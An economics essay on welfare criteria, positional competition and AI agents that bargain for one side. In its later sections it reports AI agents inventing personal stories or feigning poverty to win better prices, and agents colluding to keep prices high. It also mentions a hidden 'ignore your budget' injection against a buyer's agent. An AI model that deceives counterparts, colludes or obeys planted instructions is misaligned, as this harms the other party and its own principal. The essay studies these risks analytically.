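Few people would let a one-dollar loss to a poor person block enormous gains to everyone else. Parfit described a milder view, prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. Suppose that a person's wellbeing is ln c, as it is when η is 1, and that society scores each person's wellbeing w as −e^(−w), which gives more weight to gains by the worse off. The score is then −1/c, the same formula as for η = 2. So a utilitarian and a prioritarian could agree about how much the drivers suffer, yet the utilitarian would approve the reorganisation and the prioritarian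 would reject it. Someone who proposes an η of 2 may be describing how people value money or how much priority they think the poor should have.

### Can small gains outweigh a heavy loss?

For any finite η, the reorganisation raises the weighted sum if enough people gain from it. With η = 2, about 1.33 million households gaining $60 each would outweigh the drivers' losses. If each gained only a cent, it would take about eight billion households. Rawls objected that adding up people's gains and losses treats society as if it were one person, who can reasonably accept pain today for a benefit tomorrow, whereas here a driver loses a third of his income and other people save the $60.

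The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated the objection with a worker trapped under equipment in a television station. Rescuers could spare him an hour of painful electric shocks only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought they should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. If we compare complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon did, a driver who loses $15,000 has a much stronger complaint than a household that misses out on $60, and the number of households doesn't matter.

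Taken strictly, Scanlon's view would forbid a lot that most people accept. Building a motorway will almost certainly kill some workers, and the benefit to each motorist is a few minutes a day. Scanlon's defenders can say that each worker accepted a small risk in return for pay, but the drivers made no such bargain. Other philosophers add up smaller claims only if each is close enough in seriousness to the largest one. A thousand people who each lose $10,000 might outweigh one who loses $15,000, while no number of people who lose $60 could. These philosophers have to choose a cut-off, and any cut-off will treat two nearly identical cases very differently.

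The disagreement matters much less if the households compensate the drivers. A levy of $30 a household removes the drivers' financial loss, so even someone who refuses to add up small gains has little reason to object. A smaller levy is enough for the reorganisation to pass on a weighted sum. With η = 2, a levy of $10 a household would raise each driver's income to $35,000 and cut the drivers' total welfare loss to 0.0127, against a gain of 0.0139 for the households. Each driver would still be $10,000 a year worse off.

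## Losses of relative position

The households can make up a driver's lost pay because the reorganisation creates more than it destroys. Some gains, such as gains in rank, leave no surplus to share. If a runner moves from third place to first, two others each drop a place, and economic growth cannot create another first place.

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, called goods of this kind positional. People value them, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce, so growth cannot satisfy the demand for distinction, exclusive access or leadership posts as it can the demand for flushing toilets, which were once a luxury but work just as well when the neighbours have one too. The American economist Robert Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, defined a positional good as one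 whose value depends on how it compares with others in the same category, such as a suit for a job interview. A candidate who buys an expensive suit makes everyone else's look worse, which Frank called a positional externality. If all the candidates buy one, they all spend more without improving their chances.

Hirsch expected people to spend a growing share of their income on positional goods as they became richer. His critics think he counted too many goods as positional. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a blog post, objects that the number of companies isn't fixed, nor is the number of good jobs in them. *Are there social limits to growth*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, adds that changes in prices may cancel the effect Hirsch expected, so richer societies need not seek status more. Many goods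 are also only partly positional. A university course, for example, teaches its students and also ranks them above people who didn't get in.

### A contest for ten places

Suppose a hundred equally good applicants compete for ten places at a school. Each has a weight of 1, and an applicant's chance is ten times their share of the total weight, so everyone has a 10% chance. An AI tutor then triples the weight of the twenty applicants who buy it, which raises the total weight to 20 × 3 + 80 × 1 = 140. A tutored applicant's chance rises to 10 × 3/140, or about 21%, and an untutored applicant's falls to 10 × 1/140, or about 7%.

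| Applicants with the tutor | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| 20 | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 99 | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| All 100 | 10% | – |

Suppose a place is worth $20,000 to every applicant and tutoring costs $500. The first person to buy tutoring raises their chance from 10% to 29%, which is worth about $3,880. The last raises theirs from 3.4% to 10%, which is worth about $1,330. Each applicant therefore gains by buying it, whatever the others do, so all hundred buy it. They end up with the same 10% chance they started with, and together they have spent $50,000.

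Each customer is better off than if they alone had not bought the tutor, but every customer is $500 poorer than if the tutor did not exist. If the tutor also teaches each applicant mathematics worth $600 to them, they all end up $100 better off than without it.

### How much people care about rank

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better*, asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000; in the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others. According to Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that compares such surveys, relative position mattered most to people for attractiveness and intelligence, and least for holiday time.

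Solnick and Hemenway's follow-up, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others* (2005), found health and safety among the least positional goods, and no significant effect of age, gender or income. Another survey, quoted by Overcoming Bias, found that women cared more about relative income than men did. The surveys disagree about who cares most about rank, but it seems fairly safe to say that people care about it more for some goods than for others.

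Nobody in these surveys had to give up real money. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) offers behavioural evidence that professional athletes who earned less than the average played worse as the gap widened. Frank also cited Japan, where average income rose many times over after 1960 while reported happiness hardly changed, although richer people within a country are usually happier than poorer ones. The Japanese evidence is weaker than it appears. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that the survey questions had changed over the years, and that happiness had risen with income during periods when the wording stayed the same.

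### When every applicant has AI

Written job applications used to work as a signal of ability. In Michael Spence's model (1973), a difficult task can reveal ability if able people find it easier. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for such a signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs and had a language model grade how well each application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as cutting their price by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

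The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, so each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its old level. The average time spent on each application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08, but by a rough calculation, the total time applicants spent on each job rose from 43 minutes to 68. AI may not be the only cause, since many newcomers joined the site.

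Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with letters that took no effort to write and so gave employers no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and workers were worse off overall, even though they no longer had to spend time on letters. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for less able workers. The simulation models an extreme case, but it shows a loss that the school example leaves out. The hundred applicants in that example were equally good, so it didn't matter who got in. When applicants differ, a contest can also help identify the better ones, and AI can make it less effective at doing so.

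Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a letter-writing tool that the same website introduced in April 2023 for members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more. Access to the tool made letters better tailored, especially for people who had written generic ones before. It also seemed to raise the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. The link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52%, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool, though some of those may have come from ChatGPT. People who had learned to write good letters therefore lost part of their advantage whether or not they used the tool. Employers relied more on work history, which probably helps established workers at the expense of newcomers. Hiring and wages did not change noticeably in the first five months.

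Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) had similar results. Language models improved cover letters, most of all for weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

None of these studies covers school or university admissions. Cui and colleagues suggest that the loss of information could do more damage there, since applicants may have no work record for selectors to use instead.

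### Envy or harm

Harvard Magazine reports that Solnick and Hemenway wondered whether it is ever possible to help someone without hurting others. Many people would say that a person who minds falling behind is merely envious, and that a fair judge should ignore envy, just as one might ignore a prude's dislike of what his neighbour reads. Counting envy would also reward people for resenting their neighbours.

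Frank accepts that much of this discomfort is psychological, but argues that losing position also has material costs. He applies John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. His main example is housing. In the United States, school quality depends heavily on nearby house prices, so a family that wants an average school needs roughly an average house. The median new house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income hardly changed. Frank thinks rich families' bigger houses raised the standard for those just below them, and so on down the income scale. Other causes, such as easier credit, may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a family that doesn't care how its house compares still has to pay more or accept a worse school. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good*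 (2010) gives the same explanation for why people say they would choose a $300,000 house where the median is $200,000 over a $400,000 house where the median is $600,000. Such answers may therefore reflect a sensible concern about schools as much as envy.

Influence is an even clearer case. Suppose a council weighs comments on a building plan by number, and a hundred residents send one each, so each has 1% of the say. If one of them instead uses AI agents to send 900, each of the others is left with about 0.1%. They have lost influence even if they never find out, so the loss can't be a matter of envy. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, warn that well-resourced groups could overwhelm public consultations in this way, and that unequal agents could give one side an advantage in bargaining.

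Mill's principle gives Frank less support than it first appears to. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that whoever succeeds in a competitive examination benefits from other people's loss, and that the losers have no right to protection from this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. His reason was that people in general do better when everyone can compete freely. That is a good reason to let a second bakery open, since its customers get cheaper bread, but a poor one to let a hundred applicants hire tutors who teach them nothing, because nobody outside the contest benefits except the tutors. The case for counting a relative loss as harm is stronger when the competition that caused it produces nothing useful.

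### Why money is a poor substitute

In the school example, the twenty tutored applicants each gain 11.4 percentage points, worth $2,286, and the other eighty each lose 2.9 points, worth $571. To compensate the eighty in full, each of the twenty would have to pay $2,286. That is their whole gain, so each would still be worse off by the $500 they spent on tutoring. The change therefore fails the Kaldor–Hicks test by $10,000, the total cost of the tutoring.

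The tutoring passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the twenty come from rich families that value a place at $30,000. After paying for the tutors, they gain about $58,600 in total, which exceeds the losses of $45,700. But as with Posner's growth hormone example, it passes only because the rich can pay more for the same thing.

Even full compensation would look inadequate afterwards. On average, about two of the eighty miss out on places they would otherwise have won. Nobody can tell which two, so each of them has $571 instead of a place worth $20,000.

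The school could compensate them with places instead. If it admitted fourteen people rather than ten, each untutored applicant would have a 10% chance again. This works for places such as those in medical training, where admitting a few more people still produces good doctors. It works less well if people want a place because only ten people get one.

When the good at stake is rank in income, compensation payments can themselves change people's ranks. Suppose that Cara earns $62,000, Ada $60,000 and Ben $50,000, and Ben's income rises to $70,000. Ada drops from second to third. If Ben pays her $3,000, she has $63,000 and is second again, but Cara is now last. The three ranks always add up to six, so if Ben rises two places, the others must fall two places between them, whatever payments are made. Ben could pay Ada enough to make her content with third place if she also cares about what money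 buys. But if the payment lifts her past Cara, Cara will have a claim for dropping to third.

### Sharing, limiting or taxing the advantage

One remedy is to give everybody the tutor, which is most attractive where the contest was already unfair. If twenty applicants had human tutors who were just as good, an AI tutor for the other eighty would raise their chances from 7.1% to 10%. The twenty's chances would fall from 21.4% to 10%, but few people would think they deserved compensation. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, similarly hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and consultants.

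The objection is that equal access may not last. Sharp and colleagues expect wide access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies charge more for better agents. If all hundred applicants have the basic tutor and twenty buy a premium version that triples their weight again, the chances return to 21.4% for those twenty and 7.1% for the rest, although everybody has now paid for a tutor.

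Another remedy is to limit use. All hundred applicants would be better off under a ban that everyone obeyed. But Cui and colleagues point out that software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable. If twenty applicants break the ban and the school can't catch them, the other eighty are each left with a 7.1% chance. A cap on the number of applications is easier to enforce, and Cui and colleagues think Freelancer.com's caps may explain why they saw no great surge in applications when the tool arrived. However, the site allowed free members six applications a month and sold a hundred for $8.95, so people could pay to get around the cap. Pattison and colleagues, writing about websites that block agents, argue that any restriction should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. A ban on AI help would fail that test if it also stopped applicants from using AI to learn.

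Frank proposes taxing positional spending, much as governments charge factories for pollution. A tax of $3,400 on the $500 tutor would keep everyone from buying it, since even the first buyer gains only $3,880. A smaller tax would deter some applicants and leave the advantage to whoever values a place most, often the richest. Governments would also have to know which goods are positional. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that if private spending is positional and public goods are not, the state should provide more public goods than an ordinary cost–benefit calculation would justify. But Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found that people made positional choices more often for public goods than for private ones.

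## AI agents that act for one side in bargaining, auctions and disputes

A sale usually creates a gain, and the price divides it between buyer and seller. Suppose a seller would take $60 for a desk and a buyer would pay $100. If they trade, the desk goes to someone who values it $40 more than the seller does. Economists call this $40 the surplus. At a price of $80, each side gains $20. If the seller uses a better AI agent and gets $90, she gains $30 and the buyer gains $10. People who haggle over a price are competing for a fixed sum, just as applicants who hire tutors compete for a fixed number of places.

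The Kaldor–Hicks test treats that shift as neutral, because the seller's extra $10 equals the buyer's loss. But it does count the cost of the agents and the deals that fail. Suppose a better agent costs $3:

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a better agent (price $80) | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Only the seller has one (price $90) | $27 | $10 | $37 |
| Both have one (price $80) | $17 | $17 | $34 |
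| Only the seller has one, and one sale in five fails | $21 | $8 | $29 |

Each side does better with an agent, whatever the other side does, so both buy one. The price then returns to $80, and each side is $3 worse off than if neither had bought one. In the last row, the seller's agent bargains so hard that a fifth of sales fall through. Her average gain is 0.8 × $30 − $3, or $21, which is $1 more than she would get without the agent, but the two sides together lose $11.

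Agents can also increase the surplus. If the buyer would pay $15 more to have the desk tomorrow and fast delivery costs the seller $5, an agent that finds this out and arranges the delivery adds $10. Agents can also complete sales that nobody would otherwise have bothered to arrange.

In an auction, the equivalent of a failed sale is a sale to a bidder who values the item less than another bidder does. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ada and $90 to Ben, and the highest sealed bid wins. Ada plans to bid $88. If her agent correctly predicts that Ben will bid $80, she can bid $81 and keep $7 that would have gone to the seller. This transfer makes no difference under the Kaldor–Hicks test. If the agent is wrong and Ben bids $85, he gets a painting that Ada values $10 more, which is a loss under the test unless she later buys it from him.

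Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $40,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $60,000, so both would do better with any settlement between those figures. The $20,000 gap is the legal cost they save by settling. If the defendant's agent cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning to 30%, the range drops to between $20,000 and $40,000. But a court is also supposed to find out who is right. If the plaintiff's claim is good, the smaller settlement gives the next defendant less reason to be careful, and the resulting accidents are a real loss. Cheap agents could also increase the number of lawsuits. A claim with a 5% chance of winning $100,000 is worth bringing if it costs $1,000 but not if it costs $10,000.

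### Agents that traded real goods

Anthropic set up a market among its staff in December 2025 and published the results the following April in *Project Deal* (2026). Its AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

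Anthropic ran the same market four times and carried out the trades from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Switching from an Opus buyer and a Haiku seller to a Haiku buyer and an Opus seller would therefore raise the price by about $5, or a quarter of the mean price of about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic cautions that its agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

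These price differences are transfers. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. That could mean that better agents create surplus, but both groups traded in the same market, so Opus users may have taken deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

The people who got worse prices did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. But a test on 28 people would miss a real two-to-one preference more than half the time. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

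The average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so upgrading from Haiku to Opus was worth roughly $14 in better prices. Someone who knew this might well pay $10 for the upgrade. If everyone did, the price advantage would disappear, and each participant would have paid Anthropic $10.

### Simulated markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain with one another over real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which another model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. When strong agents acted for both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than that, which is up to about $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less,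 and their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage because the goods still cost them the same.

Weak buyers probably lost less because strong sellers gave such small discounts that a buyer who got none would have paid only 6% or 7% more than one with a strong agent. In markets with no list price, such as those for used goods or building work, a weak buyer could lose much more.

A supply-chain experiment separates the size of the surplus from its division more clearly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a retailer and a manufacturer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment for a good that cost $30 to make and sold for $60. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. The quantity determines the expected joint profit, and the payment divides it between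 the two sides. If demand averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10, ordering 80 gives an expected joint profit of about $2,160, while ordering 60 gives about $1,795.

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. The more capable models did better, and were much less likely to sign a contract that lost money for one side:

| Type of model | Share of possible surplus | Loss-making contracts | Average rounds of offers |
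|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Least capable | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

Capability was a poorer predictor of who got the surplus. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model was also the weakest seller against the best models from the other two companies. But within one company's range, the stronger model got more. Against the same seller, a buyer using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the surplus, compared with 35.2% for one using the smaller GPT-5-mini. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold between companies.

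Agents don't yet seem much better than people at creating surplus. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI agents. They compared each group's gains with the largest total that would leave no player worse off than at the start. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of that total and the language model GPT-4o achieved 62%. A conventional program written for the game did best, at 74% to 80% across the versions, although other players often rejected its self-interested offers, so hard bargaining doesn't always destroy value. Because each group contained only one type of player, the experiment does not show how people fare against agents. The language models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

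### What the principal tells the agent

In Project Deal, some people asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to how often items sold. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

A 2025 experiment by the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had a different result. People wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. According to Qian and colleagues, the results varied more than when people negotiated directly, so people's differences carried over into their agents' deals. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with this. Anthropic's participants gave their instructions in interviews of under ten minutes, which may have left less room for skill than writing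 the whole prompt.

Liang and Xu found that one setting mattered more than anything else they varied. They told each agent how much value a deal lost for each side with every round of delay. In a well-known model of bargaining by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two sides take turns to make offers, and a side's patience δ is the share of a deal's value that it keeps after waiting one round. The side that makes the first offer then gets this share of the surplus:

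(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Here δ₁ is the first side's patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53% of the surplus. If δ₁ is 0.4 and δ₂ is still 0.9, the first side gets 16%, because the other side is more willing to wait. In Liang and Xu's experiment, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided.

Most people can't choose how much a delay hurts them, but they can tell an agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter. Giving this instruction costs nothing and could shift more money between the two sides than using a better model would. It also raises a question of honesty if the agent claims it can wait a month when the buyer it represents needs the desk tomorrow.

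### When agreement stops showing that both sides gain

Economists usually assume that a voluntary deal benefits both sides, since otherwise one of them would refuse. They can therefore call an ordinary sale a Pareto improvement without asking the buyer and seller whether they are better off. This assumption is less reliable when AI agents make the deal for them. In the consumer experiment, the agent that overspent most often exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases. Some agents paid more than the list price, often after sellers had persuaded them to reveal a large budget. In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

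Such mistakes can destroy surplus as well as transfer it. In some of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the wholesale price. If the product is worth no more than that to the buyer, any deal destroys surplus. Suppose a chair costs a shop $100 and is worth $80 to a customer. If their agents agree on $90, the shop and the customer each lose $10.

The danger is greater when people sell something important. In the freight example, if the drivers can refuse, each could hold out for anything from $15,000 to $30,000 a year. A strong agent for the households might get every driver to settle for $15,001, which is harsh but leaves nobody worse off. If a driver's own agent mistakenly accepts $12,000, he is $3,000 a year worse off than before, although the records show that he consented.

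A strong agent can also work out the other side's limit. Suppose a shop's desks cost it $60 each, and half of its 100 customers would pay up to $100 while the other half would pay up to $70. If it has to charge everyone the same price, its best choice is to sell 50 desks at $100, for a profit of $2,000. An agent that detects each customer's limit can sell all 100 and make $2,500, and nobody is worse off. But if the second group would pay $85, the shop's best single price is $85, which earns it $2,500 and saves the keener customers $15 each. Using the agent to charge those customers $100 would move $750 from them to the shop without selling any more desks.

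In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents used what they knew of the other side's constraints to anchor their offers and extract as much as possible. Agents selling in the same market also came to keep prices high together without being told to. Instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop exploitative strategies when the environment still rewarded them.

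### The ethics of acting for one side

An estate agent may keep quiet about the lowest price his client would accept, and a lawyer may argue for a client she thinks is in the wrong. The usual defence is that fair rules bind both sides and each side has its own representative, so no advocate needs to look after the opponent, and that a judge who hears both arguments is more likely to reach the right result.

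The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum examined such defences in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) and found many of them inadequate. He argued, for instance, that a lawyer who deliberately misleads a court is still deceiving it, even if the lawyer calls this advocacy. A role may give someone reasons to act, but it does not by itself cancel the wrong done to the person on the other side.

Even people who accept the usual defence should doubt it when one side is outmatched. If a merchant's agent runs on a frontier model and the customer's runs on a small model on her phone, the customer has a representative in name only, and there is no judge to notice. A defender could reply that people already tolerate large differences between lawyers, and that a customer can refuse to buy. But if her agent decides for her and doesn't recognise a bad deal, her right to refuse offers little protection.

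The person who hired the stronger agent also has a claim. If a seller pays for an agent that secretly goes easy on weak opponents, the agent has cheated her. It can decline to use certain tactics, but it should tell her beforehand. An agent that refuses to exploit an obvious mistake would give up little that the law lets its principal keep. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a firm offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per skin, a mistake that cut the price by about two-thirds. An English court refused to enforce the contract because the buyer must have known it was a mistake.

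### Developers' rules

The main guidance on negotiation from a large AI developer is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company released in January 2026 and uses directly in training (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). It distinguishes Claude's principals, those Claude acts for, from other people whose interests Claude should still take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to the other side's AI agent as long as the agent is courteous too, but it need not follow the agent's instructions and may treat the agent with suspicion if it behaves with ill intent.

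This is close to what people expect of a decent human negotiator. Claude could keep quiet about the seller's $60 limit, but it couldn't invent a rival buyer offering $95. The word "considerate" is harder to apply. It might require Claude to tell the buyer's agent if it has confused pounds with pieces. It probably doesn't require Claude to accept $80 when a weak buyer's agent would pay $90, since Claude would then be representing the buyer.

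Agents don't always meet even the clearer standard. In Project Deal, one agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to the model imitating people online. Another agent, whose owner had asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, had advertised a budget of up to $100 for a bike. It told the seller of a $75 bike that it didn't have much money, and bought the bike for $65.

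OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses a related danger, in which a third party misleads the assistant, for example with malicious instructions hidden on a website. It requires the assistant to follow its chain of command, which would help protect a buyer if the seller's agent wrote "ignore your budget". This rule protects the assistant's own user, whereas Anthropic's rule on honesty protects the person on the other side.

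Neither rule covers a developer that supplies both agents. Anthropic expects Claude will sometimes negotiate with another copy of itself. Liang and Xu's results for Qwen and OpenAI models show that two copies of a model need not split the surplus evenly. A company whose model tends to favour buyers would move money from sellers to buyers across such deals, perhaps without knowing it. Human professionals usually need both clients' consent to act for both sides. A developer could at least measure and publish how its model divides the surplus.

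### Agents for everyone, equal agents and disclosure

Sharp and colleagues use "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have fewer or worse agents than others, or none. They think this differs from unequal access to earlier technologies because agents act for people and compete directly with one another. Existing law is poorly suited to the problem because someone can lose through many small disadvantages without anyone committing a clear wrong.

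One proposal is "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. The state could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones, though relying on a single supplier could weaken competition. In Liang and Xu's results, moving from the least capable models to the middle group nearly eliminated loss-making contracts and raised the share of surplus captured by more than five percentage points, which suggests that the benefit could be large. Some of this protection should cost almost nothing, since a simple program can check a contract against the principal's limit before the agent signs. A basic agent would still lose some of the surplus to a better one, but it could stop people from agreeing to deals that harm them.

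A public agent cannot help its user deal with sellers that block it. Pattison and colleagues report that many websites forbid automated access in their terms of service. They also cite a preliminary injunction in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, which suggests that an agent may need the platform's permission as well as its user's. They argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.

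Matching agents of similar strength might be fairer, but similar strength is hard to define. When copies of Qwen bargained with each other, the buyers got 70% of the surplus. Identical models can also perform very differently when given different instructions about patience. A merchant with a strong agent has no reason to accept a weaker one, and a platform that supplied agents to both sides might favour whichever side pays its fees.

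Changing the rules so that skill matters less may work better. Most shops post one price for everyone instead of haggling, which protects poor negotiators. But a shop that posts $80 for a desk that cost it $60 loses buyers who would have paid $70. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Ada would therefore gain nothing from an agent that predicts Ben's bid. The rules would still have to prevent bidders from colluding to keep the second bid low.

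Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on what people disclose. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify their purpose and the people they act for, so that a customer would know she is dealing with the shop's agent and not a neutral adviser. Telling each side which model the other uses could warn the weaker side, but it could also show the stronger side whom to exploit, and it would encourage everyone to pay for an upgrade. Revealing a budget can cost a buyer money, as it did for those who paid more than the list price. The most useful information might be what other people recently paid. A seller who learns that a similar bike sold for $65 can reject an offer of $38 without knowing anything about the agent that made it.

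## Whether many efficient decisions leave nearly everyone better off

Many economists defend the Kaldor–Hicks test by arguing that, although any single decision that passes it may hurt some people, different decisions hurt different people. They conclude that if a society always takes the option whose gains exceed its losses, nearly everyone will come out ahead in time, even if nobody ever pays compensation.

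In his 1938 paper *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, Hotelling argued that a bridge should charge drivers only what each crossing costs, which is almost nothing, and that taxes should pay for building it. Taxpayers who never cross a given bridge then lose. But he thought that if the projects were scattered roughly at random, most people in every part of the country would gain from the programme as a whole. In 1941 Hicks wrote that if a community made every change that passed the compensation test, and no others, it could not be sure that all its members would benefit, but almost all of them would probably be better off after a long enough time.

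Polinsky (1972), in *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria*, put the idea in terms of probability. A bundle of changes with random enough effects can offer everyone an expected gain and almost no chance of ending up worse off. This amounts to applying the ex ante Pareto criterion to the whole bundle. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, want economists to drop hypothetical compensation and justify cost–benefit analysis by its actual results over many projects. They point out that finding and paying the losers from each project often costs more than the project gains. They also claim that their rule avoids the reversals possible under Kaldor's test, because it involves no hypothetical redistribution. But the rule still adds up gains and losses in money, and Boadway showed that the total can be positive both for a change and for its reversal.

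### How losses even out

Suppose that each decision brings a person an average gain of 1, in any unit, and that gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. After one decision, 46% of people are worse off. After n independent decisions, a person's total gain averages n, but its standard deviation is only 10√n, because good and bad results partly cancel. After 100 decisions, the average and the standard deviation are both 100, so only people more than one standard deviation below the average are worse off, which is about 16%. After 1,000 decisions, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only 316, so fewer than 0.1% are worse off.

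Suppose each person also has a lasting tendency to win or lose, perhaps because of where they live or what they are trained to do. People's long-run averages still centre on 1, but with a standard deviation of 1 across people. The standard deviation of the total becomes √(100n + n²), which eventually grows as fast as the average total.

| Decisions | Share behind if results are independent | Share behind with a lasting tendency |
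|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 100 | 16% | 24% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 17% |
| 10,000 | Almost nobody | 16% |

With the lasting tendency, the share of people who are behind never falls below 16%, the share whose own average result is below zero. Further decisions put these people further behind on average. But the tendency accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the results of any one decision, so an analyst who checked a single decision for bias would probably not notice it.

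Zerbe and Scott tested the argument by simulating up to 100 public projects at a time. Each project's benefits exceeded its costs and went in equal shares to people picked at random, while everyone paid through income tax. With 20 projects or more, about 90% of people usually came out ahead, and adding more did not raise that figure. The other 10% lost partly because of how the costs were shared. The top tenth of earners paid about 70% of the cost of every project but were no more likely than anyone else to benefit, so they tended to lose however many projects were added. When Zerbe and Scott divided the costs equally instead, everyone came out ahead in most runs.

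Zerbe and Scott also let winners become more likely to win again. In one version, each win multiplies a person's weight in the next draw by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9, so after ten projects someone who always won is about seven times as likely to be picked as someone who always lost. At least nine people in ten still came out ahead in 91% of runs when the adjustment was smaller than this, but in only 60% of runs when it could be anything up to 30%. They accept that they cannot assume nearly everyone will gain if the same people keep winning.

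The simulated projects were very good, with benefits averaging twice their costs, and nobody could lose a job or anything else beyond the tax they paid. The people who remained worse off were also the richest, and many readers will mind that less than losses to people on $45,000 a year.

### Losses too large to win back

Suppose that a region made 501 changes like the freight reorganisation, each hurting a different 2,000 people. Everyone would lose $15,000 a year once and gain $60 a year 500 times, ending up $15,000 a year ahead. But if the 2,000 losers from each change were random, about 26% of people would lose at least twice and end up worse off. It would take about 5,000 such changes to reduce that share to 0.3%, and no region makes that many changes of this size in a working life. The defence works much better for decisions that cost each loser a few dollars, like where to build a bridge.

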